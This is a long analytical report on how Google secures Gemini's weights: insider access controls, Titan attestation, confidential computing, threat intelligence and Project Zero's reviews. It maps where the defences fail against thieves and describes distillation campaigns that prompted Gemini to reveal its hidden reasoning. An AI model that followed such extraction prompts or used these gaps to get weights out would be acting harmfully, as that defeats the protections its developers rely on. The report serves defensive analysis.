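However, a researcher who studies how the model works internally may need to examine the weights with new code that nobody has reviewed. Google's alternative controls for machine learning would then apply. If the researcher needed broader access to the storage, someone else might have to approve temporary membership in the role that owns it.

The same controls have very different effects on three kinds of thief.

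| What the thief wants | Outsider with a stolen password | Outsider who controls a trusted laptop | Authorized researcher who means harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To log in | Fails without the security key and a recognized device | Can act as the employee until someone notices | Succeeds |
| Research documents and code | Gets none | Gets what the employee can open | Gets what the job requires, and perhaps more |
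| Scores from an approved test | Gets none | Probably gets them | Gets them |
| A copy of the weights | Gets none | Gets one only if the employee could copy them alone, or a colleague approves | The same, but colleagues are more likely to trust the request |

An outsider with only a password will struggle to get in because BeyondCorp also requires several other things. This is a real improvement on the network Walker described, where getting inside was most of an attacker's work. It also protects against one of the cheapest ways to attack a company, so it should stop many of the amateurs and opportunists at the bottom of RAND's scale.

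BeyondCorp depends on detection to stop an outsider who controls an employee's laptop. Google can restrict the laptop in less than a second once it knows the device is compromised, but a capable intruder will try to keep it looking healthy. Until Google detects the intrusion, the intruder can read whatever the employee can, which could include a good deal of unpublished research. The production controls are stronger against this attack because Google designed them on the assumption that someone else might control an employee's account. A second person's approval is useful whether the first person is dishonest or has been hacked.

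A malicious researcher is the hardest case because the controls are supposed to let researchers work. A researcher whose job involves only approved tests can't get the weights without deceiving a colleague or finding a flaw in the system. If the job involves running new code on the raw weights, protection depends largely on the alternative controls and on whether anything limits how much data can leave. A researcher who wants research secrets may not need to defeat any access control; Linwei Ding was a Google employee when he copied the company's files.

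Google's security staff monitor people with administrative access and investigate unusual patterns. But a researcher who reads many documents about a new training method may be stealing it or joining the project, and the two can look alike for weeks.

### What does Google say about the weights themselves?

Almost everything above is Google's own description of controls for its services in general, and none of it is specifically about Gemini's weights. Google Cloud describes service identities and the check on new programs as standard for everything on Borg, although the check can be loose. It also describes security keys and managed devices as standard for employees. The main documents on the production environment date from May and June 2024.

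Curry and Beanish come closest to answering this question. Their guide includes a control to "minimize internal access to models, weights, datasets, etc.", which covers both storage and production use. But they wrote it for companies that use Google Cloud. Among the measures Google provides for this control, they list encryption by default and tools that customers can set up for their own models. The guide shows that Google recognizes the problem, but Curry and Beanish don't report how many of Google's own staff are denied access.

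Google's policy on dangerous models covers the weights directly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, says the new Security Level 2+ standard calls for more protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments. The standard sets a target and does not describe the system Google has in place. The measures attached to the framework's higher levels, including security level 3, raise separate questions about what Google has promised and when.

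Google is much more explicit about customer data. In its account of privileged access, Google Cloud says that its personnel "can't access customer data without another individual approving the request". Cloud customers can also use logs to see when Google's staff have looked at their data. Google has made no equally clear public statement about Gemini's weights, and no outsider receives a log of who has opened them. This may be because customers ask for such promises, while Google is the only owner of the weights and has no one else to reassure. Still, Google can enforce the approval rule for millions of customers' files, so it should be able to enforce it for a much smaller number of checkpoints.

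Google probably uses at least its ordinary production controls for Gemini, because the model runs in the same environment and its weights are sensitive. Google is much less certain to use the strictest settings, because researchers need more freedom with a model than an engineer needs with the login system. In 2025, the company advertised for an engineer to strengthen access controls alongside DeepMind, which suggests it thought the controls still needed improvement.

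Google doesn't publish how many people can read Gemini's weights, how many can do so without a colleague's approval, how many copies exist, or how often staff use the emergency overrides on the systems that hold the weights. Releasing the first two numbers probably wouldn't help an attacker much, and outsiders would learn more about the risk of theft from them than from another description of the Access Proxy.

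## What do Titan chips and Google's own AI hardware protect?

Software enforces Google's rules about which programs may read the weights, so an attacker who replaced a server's operating system could ignore those rules and copy whatever the server decrypted. To prevent this, Google puts a small security chip called Titan in its servers. Titan checks the software a server starts with, and other systems will not work with a server that fails the check.

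### How Titan checks a machine

The first code a server runs is firmware, low-level software stored in a memory chip on the circuit board. Malicious firmware is hard to remove because it takes control before the operating system starts and survives when someone reinstalls that system. Titan sits between the firmware's memory chip and the main processor, so it can read every byte before the processor does. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, a machine starts like this:

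1. Titan holds the processor in reset so that it can't run anything.
2. Titan tests its own memory for tampering and verifies the signature on its own firmware.
3. Titan verifies the signature on the processor's firmware, and blocks the processor from reading it until the check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which runs the firmware and begins loading the operating system.

From then on, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. The measurement is often a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters that layer's code.

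Titan also gives the machine an identity, which starts with a secret that each chip generates and burns into its own circuits. This happens in a closed room with no people in it, at an outside contractor's plant. The equipment that programs the chip never receives the secret, only a matching public key, which goes into a Google database. Google can later check a chip's key against that database to tell whether the chip is genuine.

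Every production machine needs a credential to communicate with the others, and Google Cloud says Titan keeps this credential encrypted. The machine can decrypt it only if the measurements match the software Google has chosen for it. A server that starts with the wrong operating system therefore can't prove its identity, and other machines won't exchange traffic with it. Google uses the same method to force updates. After fixing a flaw in the operating system, it issues new credentials that only the fixed version can decrypt and revokes the old ones.

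Other systems can also check a machine directly through attestation, in which the machine sends cryptographic proof of the hardware and software it is running. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how the job scheduler checks a machine before giving it any work. The scheduler sends a fresh random number to each security chip in the machine, since a modern server may have several. Each chip signs its measurements together with the number and returns them, so an attacker can't replay an old response. The scheduler compares the measurements with a signed policy written for that machine. If they don't match, the machine gets no jobs or user data, and an automatic repair system tries to reinstall its software.

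Google Cloud says most failures come from faulty software updates rather than attacks. These failures often test the system's ability to isolate machines, but a real attack could at first look like another faulty update.

The wiring between Titan and the processor is a known weak point. Google Cloud acknowledges that someone with physical access might attach a device there and try to capture the decrypted credential. A newer design, Caliptra, puts the security circuit in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed wire to tap.

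Outsiders can examine some of this technology. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced production of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that Google has developed with other companies and universities since 2018. Google uses OpenTitan in its Titan chips, so researchers can look for flaws in a related design, but they can't check which chip is in a particular Google server.

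### Do the machines that run Gemini have this protection?

Google trains and serves Gemini largely on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for AI. A TPU does most of the arithmetic, while an ordinary processor alongside it loads the data and runs the surrounding software, so both need protection.

Titan is part of Titanium, Google's server security hardware. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists the other parts, including Caliptra, custom motherboards without the connectors an intruder would need, and separate processors that encrypt data on its way to disks and networks. It says Caliptra helps verify the firmware of hardware including TPUs, CPUs and GPUs. *Titan hardware chip* says only that Titan "might be paired" with a machine-learning accelerator.

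Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief on a private AI service for phones, states most directly that Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware, starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, who both work at Google, described Titan as "deployed across our fleet" in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (June 2026). No outsider has published an inventory of Google's TPU machines.

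Machines with TPUs from Trillium onwards therefore almost certainly have Titan and at least part of the wider design. Older TPU machines probably have Titan but may lack the rest. It is less clear which features Google uses when those machines train Gemini because, according to the brief, Google extended Titanium for the phone service.

Titanium's separate processors can encrypt network traffic with little loss of speed, but Google Cloud says some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms" instead. Google Cloud doesn't describe these mechanisms, so outsiders can't tell whether they are as good as the standard encryption.

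### What does Google gain by designing its own chips?

A company that buys AI chips has to trust the supplier's firmware and wait for the supplier to fix any flaws. Google can write and sign more of this firmware itself, build a security circuit into the chip, and revoke a bad version across its data centers. Its newest machines extend this control. TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026) reports that Google pairs its latest TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for serving, with its own Axion processors and custom networks.

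Designing its own boards seems useful to Google because it can build in the login system it wants. When it uses another company's server design, it routes the server's management traffic through its own security processor so that it doesn't have to rely on that company's login system.

Google does not fully control its hardware. Outside contractors handle part of the manufacturing, including the stage at which Titan chips receive their identities. Google Cloud says that Google keeps some servers in other companies' data centers, where it adds its own cameras, biometric checks and metal detectors to the owner's security. Designing chips also gives Google more secrets to protect, such as the chip files that Linwei Ding stole.

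A custom chip is not in itself a barrier to copying weights. The TPU has to multiply the weights by numbers derived from the user's request, and it can't do that while the weights are encrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The paper is explaining why user data has to be readable inside the chip, and the same is true of the weights. Every machine that runs Gemini therefore holds a usable copy of at least part of the model.

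Gemini's weights can also be used on chips other than TPUs. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on a test with outside evaluators, describes Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite running on an NVIDIA H100, a chip that many companies own or rent. Someone who stole weights from a TPU machine would need the skill to write or adapt software for other chips, but a group able to break into Google's data centers could probably do this.

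### Can Google hide the weights from its own administrators?

Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data from a machine's operator while a program is using that data. The program runs in an isolated area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and the processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the operator's software can't read. Attestation lets the data's owner check which program is running before sending it anything.

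An enclave can protect the data or the model in an AI system, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the two separately. A hospital might want to hide patient records from the company that runs the model, while a developer that rents computers might want to hide its weights from the computers' owner. Google owns both Gemini and the computers, so it has no outside owner to hide the weights from. It could still use an enclave to hide them from individual administrators, which would be a useful defence against an insider or a hacked account.

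Google sells confidential computing to its cloud customers, but in 2026 they can't attach TPUs to a confidential virtual machine, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*. They can attach certain NVIDIA chips, but they can't join those confidential machines into clusters, which rules out very large models. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, so it would need at least 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

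The product announcements from that summer are consistent with this. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google's new confidential AI products, which use NVIDIA chips. Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's data centers, where it also uses NVIDIA chips, along with Intel processors and Google's Titan. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. A customer with such strict requirements couldn't have met them with Google's standard TPU product, though Apple may have had other reasons to prefer NVIDIA.

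Google has used confidential computing to protect Gemini's weights at least once, in the test that *Double Blind Evals* describes. Outside evaluators usually have to show the developer their test questions or ask it to hand over the weights. In this test, Google put the model in an enclave, the evaluators sent in their questions, and neither side could see what the other had supplied. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the test in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute took part, as did the research institute AVERI with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test, also describes it in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

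The test shows that Google can let someone use a Gemini model on an isolated machine without exposing the weights to that person. But it used one of Google's smaller models and ran on NVIDIA hardware. The enclave hid the weights from visitors, but Google's own staff supplied them, so it did not protect the original copy from staff.

### Does Private AI Compute protect the weights?

Google has also built something close to an enclave for TPUs, which it uses in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025. The service lets a phone send a task to a larger Gemini model in a data center. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives the example of summarizing recordings on Pixel phones. Google aims to prevent anyone except the user, including Google itself, from reading the data.

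A request first passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It then reaches a Google server inside an AMD enclave. That server checks the machines further along before passing the request to a "hardened TPU platform", where Gemini produces an answer. Google discards the user's data when the session ends.

Google describes the platform's security as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). It says that only attested programs can run there, that staff can't open a command line, and that administrators can't reach the data even in an emergency. Google also mentions memory encryption, but doesn't specify whether it covers the memory attached to the TPU, which has to hold the model's weights while the TPU works.

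Several of these measures would make model weights harder to steal. Preventing administrators from opening a command line on the machine removes one way to copy the model. Google also blocks data from leaving the system by default and encrypts traffic between the machines. If Google ran every copy of Gemini this way, it would have a much stronger defence against theft by its own staff.

However, Google designed the service around user data, and does not promise in its brief to protect weights. The TPU has to load the weights from another system, and copies remain in the systems that store and train the model. Google also serves Gemini through many other products, so a thief who could choose between copies would avoid the hardened machines.

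NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed Private AI Compute for Google in 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. The report, by Anderson and colleagues, is the best outside evidence on Google's AI hardware. The consultants concluded that users would have strong protection from malicious insiders. A lone administrator shouldn't be able to extract user data, because that would require compromising the TPU hardware, the key store or Borg's central controller, and Google has procedures to stop one person from doing so. Google as a whole could still extract the data if it decided to.

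Some of that conclusion probably applies to the weights on the same machines, since an administrator who can't read a user's message in memory should have trouble reading the model beside it. But NCC Group assessed only the protection of user data. The three problems it rated as medium risk could crash a program or reveal who had sent a request. The consultants looked at the TPU platform during a review of the whole architecture, which took 21 of the 100 person-days. The detailed reviews that followed concentrated on other components, such as the front-end server and the relay.

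Two of the detailed checks bear indirectly on the weights. When a program crashes, the computer may save a copy of the program's memory to help engineers find the fault. If the program serves a model, that copy could include weights. Google had turned this feature off for the main programs and showed the consultants over a shared screen that a crash produced no such copy. Two settings on the model-serving program still allowed a remote version of the feature, which Google said collected information about the crash without exposing memory.

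The consultants also quickly reviewed the lists of services that the programs may contact, which included more than 370 connections, to catch any that might leak private data by accident. Google's team acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore the lists, so the stronger barrier is the approval a program needs before it can run.

Google published cryptographic fingerprints of the programs in the service and promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence in later releases. At the time of the review, an auditor still needed Google's permission and access to its internal systems. No comparable outside review has covered the machines that train Gemini or store its checkpoints.

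### Which thefts would the hardware stop?

The hardware is most useful against people who handle the machines. Stealing a drive would get around any limit on network traffic, and a drive the size of a coin purse can hold 2 terabytes. Google uses metal detectors to catch people carrying drives out, but Google Cloud says its encryption doesn't rely on them. The machines attached to the drives never store the decryption keys permanently. The system that holds the keys can also require proof of a machine's identity and firmware before releasing one, so a thief couldn't simply read the drive by plugging it into a modified server.

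Memory is harder to protect because the data in it is in use. Someone could freeze a memory module to preserve its contents, pull it out and read it elsewhere. Google encrypts memory in its confidential machines and in ordinary machines at less secure sites on the edge of its network. This suggests that Google relies on guards, cameras and locked doors to protect some machines in its main data centers from this attack.

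Attestation is much less useful against a flaw in an approved program. It shows which program started, but the startup measurements stay the same if an attacker later takes control of that program. An enclave doesn't help either, because the attacker is already inside it. For SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits outgoing data, which could slow the theft, but Google's description of Titanium doesn't mention any.

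The hardware also does not stop an employee who has permission to read the weights, because the laptop, the server and the program are all genuine.

The table assumes a recent TPU machine with the Titanium protections that Google describes.

| Threat to the weights | What the hardware does | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone tampers with the firmware | Prevents the machine from joining the data center, and detects the change | A device attached to the wiring between Titan and the processor |
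| Someone steals a drive | Prevents the thief from reading it | A thief who also obtains the key |
| An administrator turns malicious | Prevents direct access in an enclave and, according to Google, on the hardened TPU platform | Other machines, which depend on approval rules |
| An attacker takes over a running serving program | No bearing, unless the attacker also changes the startup software | The program needs readable weights to work |
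| An insider with permission copies the weights | No bearing | The hardware treats the request as legitimate |

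## What do the Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant do for Google's own models?

Besides defenses such as login checks and security chips, Google employs people who study who particular attackers are, what they want and how they break in. Many of them belong to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which combines Google's Threat Analysis Group with the intelligence staff of Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022. There is good evidence that they help protect Gemini from people who try to copy it using its answers, but much less that they help guard the model's weights.

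### Two teams with different jobs

The Threat Analysis Group tracks and counters hacking by governments, according to techyes, a technology news site. It concentrates on attacks against Google and its users. Because Google runs Gmail, its analysts may notice one group of hackers sending similar messages to a diplomat, a journalist and a Google employee, a pattern none of the three could see alone.

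Companies usually hire Mandiant after a break-in to find out how the intruders got in, what they took and whether they are still there. This work lets Mandiant see what attackers do inside a network. Mandiant also had analysts who turned these findings into intelligence for paying customers. When Google completed its purchase of Mandiant, Google Cloud said the intelligence team was spread across 22 countries.

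Google put analysts from the Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant into one group, which was publishing under its present name by January 2025. Sandra Joyce leads Google's threat intelligence work, according to her Google Cloud biography. Merging the records took longer, and The Stack reports that the group announced a single naming system for hackers in July 2026 to replace the separate ones it had inherited. When two teams use different names for the same hackers, an analyst can miss that two cases are connected.

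Mandiant still sells investigations. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) lists Mandiant Consulting and the Google Threat Intelligence Group as separate contributors. Google also sells threat intelligence, through a product that Potti and Joyce (2024) announced in *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence*. These teams therefore spend much of their time on customers.

### How a finding becomes a defence

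A hacking campaign that Google disclosed in June 2026 shows what this work involves. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* reports that a group Google calls UNC6508 stole data from academic, medical and military research institutions. The hackers exploited flaws in servers running REDCap, a web application for surveys and databases, and stole login details. They then made the victims' email systems forward any message containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account they controlled. They were looking for research on artificial intelligence, among other subjects.

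Analysts begin such a case by collecting indicators, the traces an attack leaves, such as web addresses, fingerprints of malicious files and the attackers' email accounts. They compare these with older cases to judge who is responsible, a step called attribution. Google can then close the attackers' accounts, block their websites and warn the victims. In this case, it notified each organization it had identified.

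Engineers can also turn a finding into a detection rule. For example, a rule could raise an alarm whenever someone sets up automatic forwarding to an outside account for messages that match a long list of terms. A rule based on attackers' behavior usually stays useful for longer than one based on their web address, which they can replace within minutes.

Attackers sometimes reveal indicators to Google through their own use of Gemini. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, an Iranian group posed as university students and asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the addresses of the group's control servers and its encryption keys, and these details enabled a wider disruption of its campaign.

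Google also acts against services that many attackers share. It has disrupted NetNut, a network that routes traffic through other people's home devices so that it seems to come from ordinary households. Google Cloud estimates that NetNut included at least 2 million devices. It also says that operators of these networks respond to disruption by buying capacity from their competitors, so the benefit may be temporary.

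The same methods could protect Google DeepMind. If UNC6508 attacked the lab, Google's Detection and Response group could search for the malware and forwarding rules that the hackers used elsewhere. Such searches would help less against hackers nobody had seen before, and hardly at all against an employee like Linwei Ding.

### Attempts to copy Gemini through its answers

The group has documented model extraction more clearly than any other kind of attack on Gemini. The attacker asks Gemini questions covering the abilities they want to copy, then trains another model, called the student, on the answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the student gives a higher probability to each word of Gemini's answers.

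The most valuable material for the student is often Gemini's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before giving an answer. The full reasoning for a mathematics problem gives the student a method to imitate rather than just one result. Google usually shows users only a summary of these steps.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's full reasoning. One instruction told Gemini that its "thinking content" must be in the user's main language. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks, and the analysts concluded that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

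Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time, "lowered the risk" and protected Gemini's internal reasoning. It doesn't say who was responsible or how many prompts Gemini had answered by then. Even without the full reasoning, the attackers could have trained a student model on the summaries and final answers.

The attackers used Gemini as customers do, without breaking into Google's systems or stealing the weights. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, or about 8 kilobytes of text, 100,000 answers would come to 0.8 gigabytes. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from earlier takes up 2,500 times as much space. More importantly, the answers record how Gemini responded to certain questions, and an attacker can't work out all its weights from them.

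The campaigns have since grown. In September, Google said that coordinated attempts to distill its models now happen regularly (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Some involved more than 100 million prompts, about a thousand times the figure from February, and covered images, audio and video as well as text. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, a Japanese account of the same findings, attributes the 100 million figure to one attack.

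At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 answers of that length would cost $2,000 and 100 million would cost $2 million, so attackers working at the larger scale have a good reason to use other people's accounts. ITmedia reports that they spread their questions over thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, which also makes the campaign harder to notice. Stealing a customer's login is a break-in, but it gives the attacker the customer's access to Gemini, not Google's access to the weights.

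In February, Google blamed the attacks on private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) called the attacks a type of corporate espionage. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had identified Chinese companies, while Google had not.

In September, US agencies made a more specific accusation against six Chinese companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the models that each company copied from. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used two preview versions of Gemini 2.5, Moonshot AI used several Gemini 2.5 models, and MiniMax used models up to Gemini 3 Pro. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware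 of the campaigns.

This is useful outside support for Google's claim that others are copying Gemini on a large scale, but some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 several months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. It is also unclear whether any of the named companies ran the 100,000-prompt campaign.

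Google responds to extraction by closing accounts, and says it may take legal action. It also says it has defences that make a student model perform worse. The US agencies similarly recommend that companies watch for signs of copying, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

The research paper *DOGe* shows one way to alter a model's answers. The method retrains only the model's last layer, so that the answers stay accurate for ordinary users but mislead a student model trained on them. Google hasn't described its own method in enough detail to tell whether it is similar.

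Futurism accuses Google of a double standard for calling distillation theft when it trained Gemini on large amounts of other people's material without permission. That objection is fair, but Google still has a commercial reason to prevent distillation. CNAS points out that distillation also gets around the measures companies have paid for to protect their weights.

### Have state hackers attacked a frontier developer?

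The Google Threat Intelligence Group said in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hackers it tracks. That statement is limited to known groups and to attacks on the models themselves, so it doesn't clearly cover a state hacker who takes over a DeepMind researcher's account to read unpublished work.

The group also can't report attacks it doesn't notice. UNC6508's campaign lasted from September 2023 to November 2025, and the hackers stole data for more than a year before anyone detected them. Google probably watches its own systems more closely than a university does, but a skilled attacker could still stay hidden for some time.

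The September report seems less reassuring. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* says that state-sponsored groups and criminals increasingly targeted private AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. It adds that this targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies" to government, military and healthcare organizations. The wording suggests that frontier companies were among the targets, but the magazine doesn't name any or describe an attack.

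Other accounts don't settle the question. Neither Mitchell nor SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, which both cover the September report, mentions a state intrusion at a frontier developer. Nor does Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), which covers the group's November report. The February statement shouldn't be read as a description of 2026.

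However, Mandiant has investigated the theft of a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organization. Mitchell says the attackers also took drug research, then threatened to publish both unless the victim paid. In another case, attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Criminals clearly know such files are valuable. But a healthcare organization probably has weaker defences than Google, so the healthcare case is poor evidence that the same criminals could steal Gemini.

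The group sometimes reports attacks on Google. In 2025, it disclosed that criminals had got into one of the company's corporate databases. But Google might not disclose every attack on DeepMind, especially during an investigation.

### Hackers who use Gemini against others

Most of what the group publishes about AI concerns people who use Gemini or its rivals to attack others. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) lists groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea. One North Korean group used Gemini to research cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries, so it could pose as a recruiter.

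Google can respond directly because the attackers are its users. The Chinese group UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Google says Gemini refused the group's requests that broke Google's rules, and that the company disabled the accounts and other assets involved. DeepMind then used what the analysts learned from such cases to improve Gemini and its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests.

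These reports also track how quickly attackers are automating their work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the group as saying in September that it hadn't yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November, the group had found a system called exploit_agent that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update to identify the flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. The operator appeared interested in French websites.

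Some of this changes the risks DeepMind faces, though none of it is evidence of an attack on the laboratory. If attackers can exploit a flaw soon after a fix is published, Google has less time to install the fix on its own machines. Help Net Security also reports that underground shops resell stolen access to frontier models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, which could make a distillation campaign cheaper and harder to trace.

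North Korean workers who apply for jobs under false identities are another concern. The group says they use AI to write résumés and to sound convincing in interviews. A company that hired one would give an attacker legitimate access, and Google's researchers and engineers have access that an attacker would want. Analysts who know how these applicants operate could help Google's recruiters spot them, though this is an inference, as Google has not described such help.

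### Which of this work protects DeepMind directly?

In its February report, Google says that Google DeepMind and the Google Threat Intelligence Group found and disrupted attempts at model extraction. This is direct evidence that the group's analysts help protect Gemini. It also fits with DeepMind's job advertisements for researchers who can detect distillation and make it harder.

The link to protecting the weights and research secrets is mostly inferred. Mitchell reports that Google used its findings to improve "internal security controls" as well as its models' safety systems. That phrase is his, not Google's, and he doesn't specify which controls he means. They could include the ones on Gemini's checkpoints, or only the ones that catch fraudulent accounts.

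Knowledge of real attackers could also help DeepMind's Agentic Red Team, but that team tests AI agents, not the controls on the weights.

Google presumably gave its own security staff the same indicators about UNC6508 that it gave its customers. DeepMind's researchers use Google's email and laptops, so they probably benefit from the company's general work against government hackers. Google hasn't said whether any analyst is assigned to DeepMind, or whether the analysts can see records of who opens Gemini's checkpoints. Those records could help them recognize a known attacker using a researcher's account.

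## What does Project Zero do for the software and chips that Gemini depends on?

Titan can confirm that a server started with approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws an attacker could use to take control. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, tries to find such flaws before attackers do, mostly in products that other companies make. It publishes its findings, so the resulting fixes protect Google DeepMind's competitors too. Other researchers at Google search the company's private code, where a fix might benefit Google alone, but Google has published much less about that work.

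### How Project Zero finds and reports a flaw

A zero-day flaw is unknown to a product's maintainers, so they have had zero days to fix it. CyberScoop describes Project Zero as a team that finds and studies these flaws. Willis (2025), a member of the team, wrote that its recent work had focused on chipsets and drivers, which are the programs an operating system uses to control a chip. A flaw in one of these components ends up in every product that uses it, and the component maker's fix doesn't protect customers until the manufacturer of their product passes it on.

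Researchers can look for flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones crash it. When Project Zero finds a flaw, it reports the details privately to the product's maker. Within about a week, it also announces which product has the flaw and the deadline for fixing it.

Project Zero gives the maker 90 days to fix a bug, then publishes the technical details even if there is still no fix. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that this replaces an older rule, which gave users up to 30 more days to install a fix before the details came out. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero can still allow extra time for hardware, which is harder to repair.

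AI is the main reason for the change. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner, and a fix shows attackers where to look, so Project Zero now assumes that an attack may follow a fix almost immediately. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one. Some manufacturers objected that a short deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones.

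### Which of its findings affect Gemini?

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists 107 flaws that the team reported between January and early November 2026, but few of them concern the machines that run Gemini.

The most relevant are five flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Google's servers. The kernel keeps programs apart, so an attacker who controlled one program might use a kernel flaw to read another program's memory. On a server running Gemini, that memory could include the weights. The kernel's developers fixed all five flaws within 31 days. But the list doesn't make clear which parts of the kernel were at fault, and a flaw in a driver that Google's servers don't load wouldn't endanger Gemini.

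Another five flaws were in VirtualBox, Oracle's software for running virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real machine). People mostly use VirtualBox on their own computers, while Google Cloud uses KVM, part of the Linux kernel, so these fixes probably do little for Google's data centers. One flaw was in AMD's Radeon graphics products. None of the entries mentions TPUs, Titan chips, Nvidia or Intel. Google's engineers may still examine those chips, since flaws in Google's own hardware don't have to appear on a public list.

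Most of the other findings concern phones and laptops. Apple received 44 of the 107 reports, mainly about the code that decodes images. An attacker may be able to exploit such a flaw by sending someone a malformed picture. If the recipient is a DeepMind researcher, the attacker could take control of a trusted laptop and read whatever the researcher can open. Fixing these flaws therefore protects research secrets more than weights, which should never reach a laptop.

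Project Zero also reports flaws to Google, which received 14 of the 107 reports on the list. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's Pixel phones or Android, so having good researchers in the same company evidently doesn't guarantee that flaws are fixed quickly.

### The reviews of AMD's and Intel's secure hardware

Google's researchers have also examined the AMD and Intel hardware behind confidential computing in much greater depth, with the manufacturers' help.

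| Review published | What the researchers examined | Flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD, 2022 | The Secure Processor in third-generation EPYC server chips | 19 |
| Intel, 2023 | Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) 1.0, before release | 10 |
| Intel, 2026 | TDX 1.5, mainly its new features | 5, plus 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements |

AMD's Secure Processor is a small processor inside the main chip. It controls how the machine starts and helps encrypt the memory of protected virtual machines, so a flaw there could undermine everything that depends on it. Forshaw (2022) reports that Project Zero and Google Cloud's security team had access to AMD's source code and to finished chips to attack. They found problems ranging from misused cryptography to memory errors, and AMD fixed them.

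Project Zero and Google Cloud also reviewed the first version of Intel's equivalent technology. According to Google Project Zero (2023), Intel fixed all ten flaws the reviewers found before it released the finished products. The reviewers also suggested five areas where Intel could strengthen later versions.

The most recent review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), found a more dangerous flaw in a version already in use. It concentrated on features that Intel had added since 2023. One of these, live migration, moves a running virtual machine to another server, for instance so that engineers can repair the first one. Normally the software that manages the virtual machines can read everything it moves. TDX has to prevent this by encrypting the contents, checking the destination and making sure that only one copy runs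 at a time. The new version added almost 35,000 lines of code, which made mistakes more likely.

One flaw let the managing software take complete control of a protected virtual machine. A malicious administrator, or an intruder who had taken over the server, could have used it to defeat TDX's protection. Four other flaws could leak memory belonging to TDX itself. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

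Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* confirms the five flaws and gives the figure of 35 lesser problems. This is better evidence than most of Google's claims about its own security, because the product's manufacturer has checked the results.

These reviews protect Gemini's users more than its weights. The front-end server for Private AI Compute runs in an AMD enclave, so more secure AMD hardware helps hide what people send to Gemini through the service. The weights, however, are on TPUs further along the request path. The reviews would matter more for the weights if Google ran more copies of Gemini in enclaves on AMD or Intel machines.

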